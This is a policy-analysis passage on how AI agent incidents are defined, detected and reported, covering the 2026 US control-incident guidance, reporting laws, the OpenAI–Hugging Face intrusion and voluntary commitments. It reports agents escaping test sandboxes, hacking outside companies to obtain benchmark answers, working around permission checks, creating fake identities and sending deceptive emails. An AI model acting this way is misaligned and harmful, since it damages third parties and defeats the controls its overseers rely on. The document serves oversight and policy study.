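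Inside an organisation, an agent's identity mainly helps to establish who is responsible. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity that others can verify cryptographically and linking it to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Records should show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user, and users shouldn't be able to give the agent more access than they have themselves. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems work poorly when one agent serves several people with different permissions or starts other agents.

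NIST has made agent identity part of its AI Agent Standards Initiative. It could consider using the "agent card", a machine-readable list of an agent's capabilities, tools and permissions, which AIUC-1 includes as an optional measure. If the card also gave the agent's version number and linked to its safety report, a company deciding whether to let the agent into its systems could check what the developer had tested.

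Any such scheme would have to protect users' privacy. An online shop may need to know that its visitor is an agent and which company runs it, but it rarely needs the user's name to show a page. If every agent carried a permanent identifier tied to one person, websites could use it to follow that person from site to site.

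## What counts as an agent incident, and who must be told

A safety report that lists an agent's incidents is useful only if developers agree on what an incident is. If an agent tries to reach the internet during a test and a firewall stops it, one developer might record this as an incident and another as proof that its safeguards work. Three US agencies proposed a definition in October 2026, after several developers' agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer.

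### Control incidents and near-misses

The definition appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little human supervision. CAISI wrote it for NIST, with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits. These limits may define the task or keep people in charge of it. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. An event counts whether it happens during development, testing or use, even if it affects nobody outside the company.

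A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one. The case of the agent that ran into the firewall is probably a near-miss, because the control worked. A test that engineers believed to be isolated but that had a working internet connection is probably one too, even if the agent never used the connection.

"Significant" is the hardest word to apply. The agencies ask each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and they list severity scoring as an area for future work. Anthropic reported that Claude worked around filters and permission checks at a rate below 0.01%. At a rate just under that ceiling, a company that monitored ten million outputs would find nearly 1,000 such events. It could report all of them or none, depending on what it considered significant.

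The agencies' descriptions also differ. The NSA's press release (2026) describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". Under that wording, an agent that broke out of its test environment but touched nothing outside the company might not count, though it would under the guidance. The press release also refers to the user's intent, while the guidance refers to the operator's limits. These can be quite different, for example when an employee asks an agent to read files that company policy puts off limits. Developers should use the guidance's wording, because the purpose of recording a contained escape is to prevent the next one from getting further.

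### Attacks, misuse and mistakes

A hotel-booking agent can do harm in several ways, and only some of them are control incidents.

| Event | Example | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Hidden text in a hotel review makes the agent forward the user's emails | No, because an attacker directed it |
| Misuse | A criminal tells the agent to break into a hotel's customer database | No, because a person directed it |
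| Ordinary fault | The agent misreads a date and books the wrong week | Usually not, because it broke no limit |
| Breach of limits | The agent cancels a reservation it had orders to keep, to free up budget | Yes, if the action is significant |
| Blocked breach | The agent tries to cancel the reservation, but an approval step stops it | No, but it is a near-miss |

US law defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that jeopardises information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates or threatens to violate security policies. NIST, NSA and CISA explain that an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. An agent that hacks another company without instructions causes both kinds of incident. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment, or moves machinery when it shouldn't, may cause only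 a control incident.

Leaving prompt injection out of the definition of a control incident makes sense because the remedies differ. An agent that obeyed an attacker needs better defences against hostile text, while one that exceeded its task on its own needs tighter limits or different training. But a common incident report that covered only control incidents would omit prompt injection, the attack that customers of browser agents have most reason to fear.

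The cause may also take weeks to establish. If an agent copies a customer database to an outside server, its log may not show at first whether it was following a hidden instruction or acting on its own. Both could also contribute, for example if an attacker tells the agent to copy one file and the agent then deletes the logs without being told to. Developers should therefore report the event before classifying its cause.

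NIST has used a broader category elsewhere. In May 2026 it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces the resulting report, counts as incidents both attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. It lists as future work sharing incident information and clarifying what model developers, deployers and users are each responsible for. This matters when one company builds an agent on another's model, because the deployer may be the first to see a failure that only the model developer can fix.

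### What the October guidance asks developers to do

The agencies group their ten practices into five stages. Organisations *prepare* by designing technical controls and getting staff ready to respond. They *detect* incidents by monitoring for unexpected activity and checking that the monitors work. They *respond* by collecting evidence and shutting down undesired activity. They *recover* by verifying and strengthening containment before letting agents resume. They *report* by coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

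Much of this guidance is ordinary security practice, such as giving an agent only the access its task requires. Some is more specific to agents, such as the advice that developers should assume agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the test environment, and should tell agents clearly what is out of bounds. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) highlights the warning against relying only on other AI systems to watch an agent. Following that warning would change current practice. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because there is too much data for people to read.

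The three reporting practices serve different purposes, so a developer can't satisfy them all with one announcement. In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, Healey (2026) argues that governments should tie cyber incident reporting to public policy purposes, and the same approach works for agent incidents.

*Affected parties* need to know in time to protect themselves. If a developer has a credible suspicion that its agent has taken a company's passwords, it should tell the company immediately, because the company can change them without knowing why the agent took them. Affected parties also need a way to alert the developer, because they may notice an incident first. The agencies ask developers to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. A small company that finds an AI developer's agent in its systems shouldn't have to go through customer support.

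*Government* can warn other possible victims and look for patterns across developers. It needs an early notice and then a fuller account, including whether the agent might still be active.

*The public* needs to judge whether the developer can contain its agents. The developer can wait to publish an account until the victim has secured its systems, but the account should cover what the agent did, how long the developer took to notice and what the developer has changed. The developer can publish all this without explaining how to repeat the escape.

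The practices are voluntary and aimed mainly at training and evaluation, although the agencies say they may apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

### How the Hugging Face case became public

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. It had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking to see the models' full abilities. The agent left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the benchmark's answers (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*).

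In statements published by 22 July, OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", and Hugging Face described limited damage but said it was still investigating. A week later the known extent was much larger, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026).

| Question | Public by 22 July | Public by 29 July |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent reach at Hugging Face? | Several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets | Also administrator access to several internal systems and write access to part of the source code |
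| Did it reach customers' data? | Hugging Face was still investigating | Only challenge solutions stored in five datasets |
| Did it alter public models? | Hugging Face had found no evidence of this | Hugging Face had still found no evidence of this |
| Did it enter other services? | Press coverage centred on Hugging Face | Yes, through four accounts on four services |

Hugging Face published a timeline that reconstructed about 17,600 actions. According to the timeline, the operation lasted around four and a half days, including about two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems. An alert on the first day might therefore have prevented much of the intrusion.

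Hugging Face's first statement wasn't misleading, since it said the investigation was unfinished, and its findings about public models held up. But the number of known victims grew. On 28 July Reuters reported that the agent had also compromised an account at a second technology firm, Modal Labs. OpenAI acknowledged the four accounts, without naming the other services, and disclosed that its models had accessed a few more accounts during separate evaluations. It said none of these breaches was as severe as the one at Hugging Face. It had also deactivated the unreleased model and blocked further research access to it.

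The term "affected party" also needs a definition, as Modal's part in the case shows. Its chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, stressed that Modal had not been hacked and that the agent had exploited a customer's code. OpenAI would need to tell both the customer, who could fix the code, and Modal, which could check whether other customers were exposed. The agent also affected the people whose challenge solutions it read at Hugging Face, though not badly.

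Experts disagreed about whether the agent had gone "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that it had cheated to do what OpenAI asked. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word fitted if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than malicious goals. The October definition avoids this dispute because it depends on whether anyone directed the *action*. OpenAI had told the agent to solve hacking challenges, not to hack Hugging Face, so the case is a control incident even if the agent was still pursuing its assigned goal.

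Outsiders also wanted to know how closely OpenAI had been monitoring its agents. OpenAI said it had added monitoring that assesses an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of each step separately. Stephen Casper, who led the first edition of the AI Agent Index, inferred that OpenAI had previously lacked such monitoring and said it should be standard. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, considered the test itself normal but wanted OpenAI to publish more detail for other scientists.

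Readers could answer some of these questions from four dates in a standard incident record: when the event began, when the developer detected it, when the developer told the victim and when it told the public. A long gap between the first two suggests poor monitoring. A long gap between detecting the event and telling the victim is harder to excuse, because the victim remains exposed while the developer knows about the danger. The record should also keep earlier versions so readers can see what the developer corrected.

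### Cases at other developers

Johnson reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed cases of their models escaping from test environments and entering real organisations' systems or websites. On 8 August, NPR described Meta's case as a breach of an outside firm during security testing. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. These cases make it difficult to attribute the Hugging Face incident to one company's carelessness.

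The disclosed cases are probably an undercount. Johnson writes that many of the developers' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. This is speculation, but it is worrying that they are unsure.

The number of incidents a developer reports is a poor measure of its safety. Suppose two developers each have 20 incidents and report every one they detect. If one detects 18 and the other detects only two because it monitors less, the second will look nine times safer. A common report should therefore describe how much of the agents' activity the developer monitors and how often its monitors catch violations staged by testers.

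### Reporting duties in California, New York and the EU

Some developers also have a legal duty to report incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has imposed one since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines.

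| Regime | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovering the incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or in urgent cases an appropriate authority such as the police |
| New York | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | The state |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The EU AI Office |

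California's law covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or their alteration or theft, if it results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
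- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

New York's amended law follows these categories closely but sets a much shorter deadline. The EU also defines a serious incident by the harm it causes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies that follow the Code update their report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then send a final report within 60 days. The AI Act's separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, doesn't apply yet.

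Cybersecurity law instead places the duty to report on the organisation that was attacked. CISA is preparing a rule that would give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident. In late September, Poireault (2026) reported in Infosecurity Magazine that the rule was expected soon but key details remained uncertain. According to Fisher Phillips' *New federal cybersecurity reporting rules are on their way* (2026), reports would describe the affected systems, the timeline, the techniques used and the effect on operations. A victim that doesn't know an AI agent was responsible could describe all this accurately without mentioning AI, so the government would have to match the victim's report with the developer's.

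### Whether the Hugging Face case had to be reported

Under the October guidance, the Hugging Face case is clearly a control incident, and the intrusion was also a cybersecurity incident. It is much less clear whether the law required OpenAI to report it.

California's first three categories don't seem to fit. Nobody has reported a death or injury, and the known damage is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. The fourth category is the closest. OpenAI's agent defeated the controls meant to contain it, and its ability to do so arguably shows a higher catastrophic risk. But breaking through a barrier isn't necessarily deception, and a lawyer for the developer could add that the incident happened during a hacking test. A lawyer for the state might reply that the test was designed to elicit hacking inside the environment, not an escape from it. On the published facts, California would have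 a hard time proving that OpenAI had to report.

New York's law was not yet in force. Even if it had been, its similar categories would probably have led to the same result, so its 72-hour deadline would have made no difference.

The EU Code fits best, because it mentions cyberattacks and sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach that a model led to. OpenAI has signed the Code. But the deadline supplements the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents, and it is debatable whether an intrusion that did so little lasting damage seriously harmed property. The Act covers models that developers place on the EU market, whereas one of the two models in the test was never intended for release. OpenAI would have been wise to report the intrusion, though it could perhaps argue that it didn't have to.

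None of these AI reporting duties would have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face. They require reports to governments, which might pass the information on. The missing duty to notify victims is the most serious gap, since victims can do the most with an early warning.

The deadlines also start only when the developer discovers the incident, determines that it happened or becomes aware of the model's involvement. A developer that doesn't monitor its agents may never face a deadline, so reporting laws work only if developers also have some duty to monitor.

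High thresholds have a purpose, because if every odd action by an agent required a report, officials would receive thousands and might overlook the serious ones. But a law could use a trigger that is narrower than "significant uninstructed actions" and doesn't depend on somebody getting hurt, such as an agent gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system. This would cover Hugging Face and the four other accounts, but not an agent that merely worked around a broken permission check inside its developer's company. Developers could apply it fairly consistently, because it depends on what the agent entered rather than how bad the result was. It would miss some serious events, such as an agent sabotaging its own developer's safety research, so the existing categories should stay.

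### Sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them

Two months before the Hugging Face case, the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, warned against treating all communication about incidents as the same thing. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities.

Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments. It is usually voluntary and depends on trust. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after a particular event, usually because a law requires it. Incident response means containing the event and recovering from it, often before anyone understands what happened.

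In the Hugging Face case, response would include stopping the agent and helping Hugging Face block the agent's access. Reporting would mean notifying a government body. Sharing would mean telling Anthropic and Google which weaknesses to look for in their own test environments. A company could do any one of these well and neglect the others, for example by filing a perfect report to the AI Office without warning a rival whose test has the same weakness.

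The Frontier Model Forum would put most near-misses in voluntary channels and require reports only for events above a clear threshold. It argues that companies will share less if sharing a near-miss can trigger a legal duty. It also wants the companies that must report to help write the definitions. These companies know the systems best, but they also have an interest in narrow definitions, so victims and independent researchers should also have a say.

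The Forum's warning about deadlines is only partly convincing. It says that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if they are set on the assumption that the developer has already found the cause. The week of corrections after the first Hugging Face statements supports this. But a short deadline can allow for an unfinished investigation. Fisher Phillips notes that CISA accepts that 72-hour reports may be incomplete and relies on supplements to complete them, and the EU Code also provides for updates and a final report. The first report could just state what the developer knows, what it suspects and what it has done to stop the agent.

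In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and the Forum says the first year led to concrete safety improvements. Control near-misses don't fit clearly into these categories. The Forum describes threats as attempts to access or manipulate models without authorisation, whereas in a control near-miss the model is the source of the danger. Members could share a near-miss as a sign of "model autonomy", one of the listed capabilities, or as a weakness in a model, but a separate category would make it clearer that they should.

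### What makes near-miss reporting work in aviation

Aviation is the usual model for learning from near-misses, and the crash of TWA Flight 514 shows why. In December 1974 the plane hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it to their company, which warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

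The United States then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which still runs. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send reports to NASA, which removes identifying details, analyses the events and issues warnings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, pays for the system but doesn't run it. NASA can't punish pilots, so it's easier for them to trust it.

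The FAA also generally can't use a report to punish the person who filed it. When it learns of a violation in another way, it normally waives the penalty if the person reported within ten days, acted inadvertently and has had no recent violations. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents. Airlines must report accidents separately, and an independent board investigates them.

Several of these conditions are missing for AI agents, starting with anonymity. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models. Even without a name, a report about an agent that escaped during a hacking test of an unreleased model could have come from only a few companies, and the details that made it useful would narrow the list further.

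Pilots also usually know when they have nearly hit something, but an AI developer may not know that its agent nearly escaped unless a monitor caught the attempt. A protected channel can't collect reports of events that nobody noticed. This lack of detection may be the biggest obstacle, given the researchers' guesses about undetected escapes.

Aviation's protection for people who report mistakes is harder to apply to AI. A pilot who reports a mistake risks losing their licence, so a waiver is worth a lot to the pilot, and it does the public little harm. In AI, the reporter would often be a company that chose how much to spend on containment. A promise not to punish the company could reward it for saving money on safety and reporting the incident afterwards. A fairer scheme might protect employees who report in good faith, and protect the company only if it reports promptly and fixes the problem.

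AI also has no obvious body to receive incident reports, as NASA does for aviation. Rivals and regulators would both have to trust such a body, and it would need enough technical skill to recognize when two differently worded reports describe the same weakness. The Frontier Model Forum already has legal arrangements for sharing information, but its members control it, so a smaller developer or a victim might hesitate to send it a report.

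Some parts of the aviation model could still work now. Developers often have similar test environments and sometimes use the same outside software or contractors, so they could learn from one another's near-misses, as TWA could have learned from United's. A trial scheme could accept only reports of containment failures in which the agent reached no outside system. Developers would describe what the agent attempted, which control stopped it and how they noticed. The recipient could wait until it had several similar reports before publishing a general warning, which would make each company harder to identify. If the danger was urgent, it could privately alert developers in the meantime.

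Such a scheme would not have protected OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, just as a pilot can't use the aviation system to avoid responsibility for a crash. It might have helped before the incident, if another developer had caught an agent trying something similar and reported it.

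## What voluntary commitments ask developers to disclose

None of the AI reporting laws would have required OpenAI to warn Hugging Face about its agent. Companies can close gaps like this by promising to do more than the law requires. Since 2024 they have promised a good deal about how they will test and control their systems, but much less about what they will tell outsiders.

### The Seoul commitments and company safety frameworks

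At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with companies from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached one.

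Signatories also promised to be open about how they carried this out. They could withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but they would share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments. The commitments cover the most advanced "models or systems", which can include agents. There is no penalty for a breach.

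Companies make these promises more specific in their safety frameworks. In its October 2024 framework, for example, Anthropic promised to publish key information about how it had evaluated its models, without sensitive details. Anthropic decides what is key and what is sensitive, and it can revise the framework.

Compliance has been patchy. Twenty companies had signed, but in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR listed 12 companies with published frameworks. xAI published a draft in February 2025, missed its own May deadline for the final version and released it in August. Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, weeks before it published a model card with safety information. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. Both positions are arguable because the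 commitments set no time limit for publishing the information after a release.

The most systematic check covers an earlier set of promises, which 16 companies made to the White House from 2023 onwards. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of these companies may have good security that they don't describe in public, so the scores are a better measure of what companies disclose than of what they do.

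The AI Agent Index has the best evidence on agents. Of the 15 agents whose developers had published a safety framework, at least ten had no published results from the developer's own safety tests. A framework describes what a developer intends to do, so customers still need to find out whether the developer did it for the product they are buying.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members tell one another

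Under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025, which all six members signed, competitors tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

The Forum's claim that the agreement has already improved safety is plausible, since members' models often share weaknesses. But the exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many warnings members sent, how quickly they sent them or what anyone fixed as a result.

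Two incidents from summer 2026 illustrate what members could share under the agreement. Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers, misconfigured a test environment, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model got onto the internet and broke into another company's systems. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that Irregular described this as the same type of misconfiguration that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Meta and Anthropic both belong to the Forum. The incidents show why members should share mistakes in test environments as well as flaws in models. They don't show that the agreement failed, because they may have happened too close together for a warning to help.

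The companies that signed in 2025 did not include Nvidia, SpaceX (which now owns xAI), or the many businesses that build agents on members' models. HubSpot, for instance, would depend on OpenAI to pass on any warning that affected its customers.

### Government testing before release

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, invites developers to show the government unreleased models. The order gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well models can hack and to set a threshold for calling one a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

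Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for access. A developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together. These partners may get the model well before the public does. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that gave the government one day of access would still comply with the order.

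The order doesn't authorise any licensing requirement, and a developer that declines to take part breaks no rule. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as voluntary in form but stresses how much it sets up, including the NSA's benchmarks and the review before release. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but nobody has to publish them.

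Officials completed the framework by the deadline, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. On 4 August the White House discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies, which agreed to the arrangement. The administration doesn't plan to publish it. Nolan pieced together some of the contents from press reports and people familiar with the discussions:

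- It covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition.
- It appears to leave out open-weight models.
- Developers should submit models that are as close to ready for launch as possible.
- The government will hold the models in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and may limit access by the developer's own staff during the review.

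Smaller developers and those that release open-weight models fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Some don't know whether they could submit a model. Others see an advantage in being left out, because they would face fewer obstacles while catching up with the leaders. It's too early to know which effect will be larger. But a company can't prepare for a test without knowing whether it applies to them, and the large companies at the August meeting at least heard an explanation.

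Critics with very different politics object to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable rules, argues that a rulebook known only to technology companies can't protect the public. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, calls the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan objects to leaving oversight with national security agencies and co-sponsored a bill to give it to a civilian-led body.

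The government has a good reason to hide the test questions, since developers could train for them and attackers could learn what worries officials. This doesn't justify hiding the definitions, the procedure or the way officials choose trusted partners. NIST keeps the test data for its AITE platform secret but still publishes how the platform works.

Even full participation might not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened during internal testing. Nolan recounts that OpenAI researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. A review of a nearly finished model would come after months of such testing. The order lets developers approach the government earlier, but only to find out whether a model is covered.

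### The four layers of the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", with the leaders of six companies: Sundar Pichai (Google), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI) and Jensen Huang (Nvidia). The accord is under 400 words long, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The wording in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) and Mascellino's account in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) set out four layers.

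*Internal controls* monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should also ensure that models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

*An internal team* checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.

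*An external auditor or evaluator* independently assesses the same controls.

*An independent committee of the board* receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external checkers, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

None of the Accord's four layers requires a company to publish anything. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and the company has no duty under the Accord to share them with the government, customers or victims. The signatories say they want to build trust with customers and the public, but they could carry out every layer fully without giving either group any new evidence.

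Internal reporting is still valuable. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company months before the summer's intrusions. A safety team that reports to the board can take its warnings there when executives ignore them. But the board may share the executives' interest in keeping bad news private.

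The Accord's four layers do not mention agents, but its clause on hacking plainly concerns what agents do. Mascellino connects the clause to incidents at three signatories, including four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems. The monitoring duty applies "during training and deployment", but these incidents happened during evaluation. A company could argue that evaluation is part of training, or that it is separate from both training and deployment. The sensible reading is that the duty covers evaluation, since the signatories could hardly have meant to omit the incidents that prompted the clause.

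The Accord also binds only the companies that signed it, but other organisations run tests too. For example, a mistake by Irregular led to Meta's incident. In July the UK's AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity evaluations in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Nolan reports that the models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards. A signatory could cover such cases by requiring anyone who tests its models to follow the same controls.

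If the Accord had been in force in July, the Hugging Face intrusion would have counted as a failure of internal controls. OpenAI's internal team and auditor would have had to report on the controls to the board committee, which would have had to make sure OpenAI fixed them. The Accord would not have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face, Modal or the public.

The government has since asked for more. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". This is closer to a real disclosure duty than anything in the four layers, but it is a demand from officials, not a term the companies signed.

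### The deadlines announced in December

The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the task force met the six companies, and the White House announced five deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also "aim" for an independent board committee to meet by then to review its compliance.

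The roadmap is the only item that a company must announce. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as describing controls that stop models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways". A useful roadmap would state which agents the controls cover, including those the company uses only internally, and how outsiders will learn whether the controls work. But a company could meet the deadline with a page of general aims.

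The order of the dates limits what the first board meetings can achieve. An auditor hired on 31 December might wait a month for the standards it is supposed to check. A committee that meets on 31 January might review standards that the company adopted the same day. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan points out, so a company could meet every deadline before its auditor has found anything.

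### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions of international affairs, published ten principles for AI. They grew out of a meeting King Charles held with AI leaders in September at Dumfries House, a Scottish estate. Contributors included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and from government, universities and charities, according to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026).

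The principle most relevant to disclosure is that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", as Constantin (2026) summarises it in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*. Other principles call for caution with the most advanced AI and for humans to stay accountable where the stakes are highest. These principles can reasonably apply to agents, but they don't specify what a developer should publish. A company could call its agent transparent because users can watch it work, or because the company publishes full test results.

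The Ditchley Foundation says it didn't aim to prescribe a system of regulation. Faisal (2026) notes in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* that the principles have no list of signatories and no means of enforcement. Contributing to a text is also a weaker commitment than signing it, so nobody can hold a contributor such as Microsoft to a particular sentence. The principles may be useful later if customers or governments quote them when asking for something specific.

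### The case for voluntary commitments

Companies can sign voluntary commitments quickly. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg began thinking about what became the Accord at a state dinner the week before the signing. By contrast, the EU AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems still doesn't apply, more than two years after the Act became law. But the companies' minimum standards will take longer than the signing did, and are due six months after the Hugging Face intrusion became public.

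Company staff also run the test environments and see near-misses that legislators don't. Developers that published more than they had to have provided much of the best public evidence about agents, including Anthropic's agent tests and the tests Anthropic and OpenAI ran on each other's models. A law that prescribed one form of report might have discouraged such experiments, though a law could also set a minimum and let companies go further.

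The most convincing advantage of voluntary terms is that companies can revise them when the technology does something unexpected. California's reporting categories, which legislators wrote before the summer's incidents, fit the Hugging Face case badly, while the Accord's clause on unintended hacking describes it almost exactly. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and accepted that turning the four steps into law might later make sense. On this view, voluntary practice lets lawmakers see which requirements work before they legislate.

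The administration is among the Accord's supporters. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president praises working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Londoño (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, is more cautious in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calling the Accord a positive step in many ways but one that leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered.

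### The case against them

The most obvious weakness is that a company can break its commitments without a penalty. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and Amodei, who signed it, told reporters that the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was "still under discussion". A company that openly missed the deadline would probably face only criticism, though one that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might face legal action for misleading customers or investors.

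Criticism sometimes works, as when xAI eventually published its framework and Google its model card. But critics could act only because both companies had made public promises that outsiders could check. Voluntary promises without penalties therefore depend on publication more than laws do. The Accord doesn't require any of its reports to be public, so outsiders might never find out if a company ignored its auditor's report.

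Companies can also decline to sign. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but didn't sign the Accord. Both had signed the Seoul commitments and the Forum's agreement, so not signing the Accord doesn't show that they oppose safety promises in general. But a customer comparing Microsoft's agents with Google's can't assume that the same controls apply. Perplexity, HubSpot and the Chinese developers didn't sign either. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which already published the most about their agents.

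Developers that do sign can interpret the terms to suit themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Some safety frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards in response to what rivals do. The Accord's "minimum internal standards" leave the same room for interpretation. One company could meet the 31 January deadline by requiring an engineer to confirm before every run that the test environment has no internet connection, while another could meet it by requiring only a monthly review of logs.

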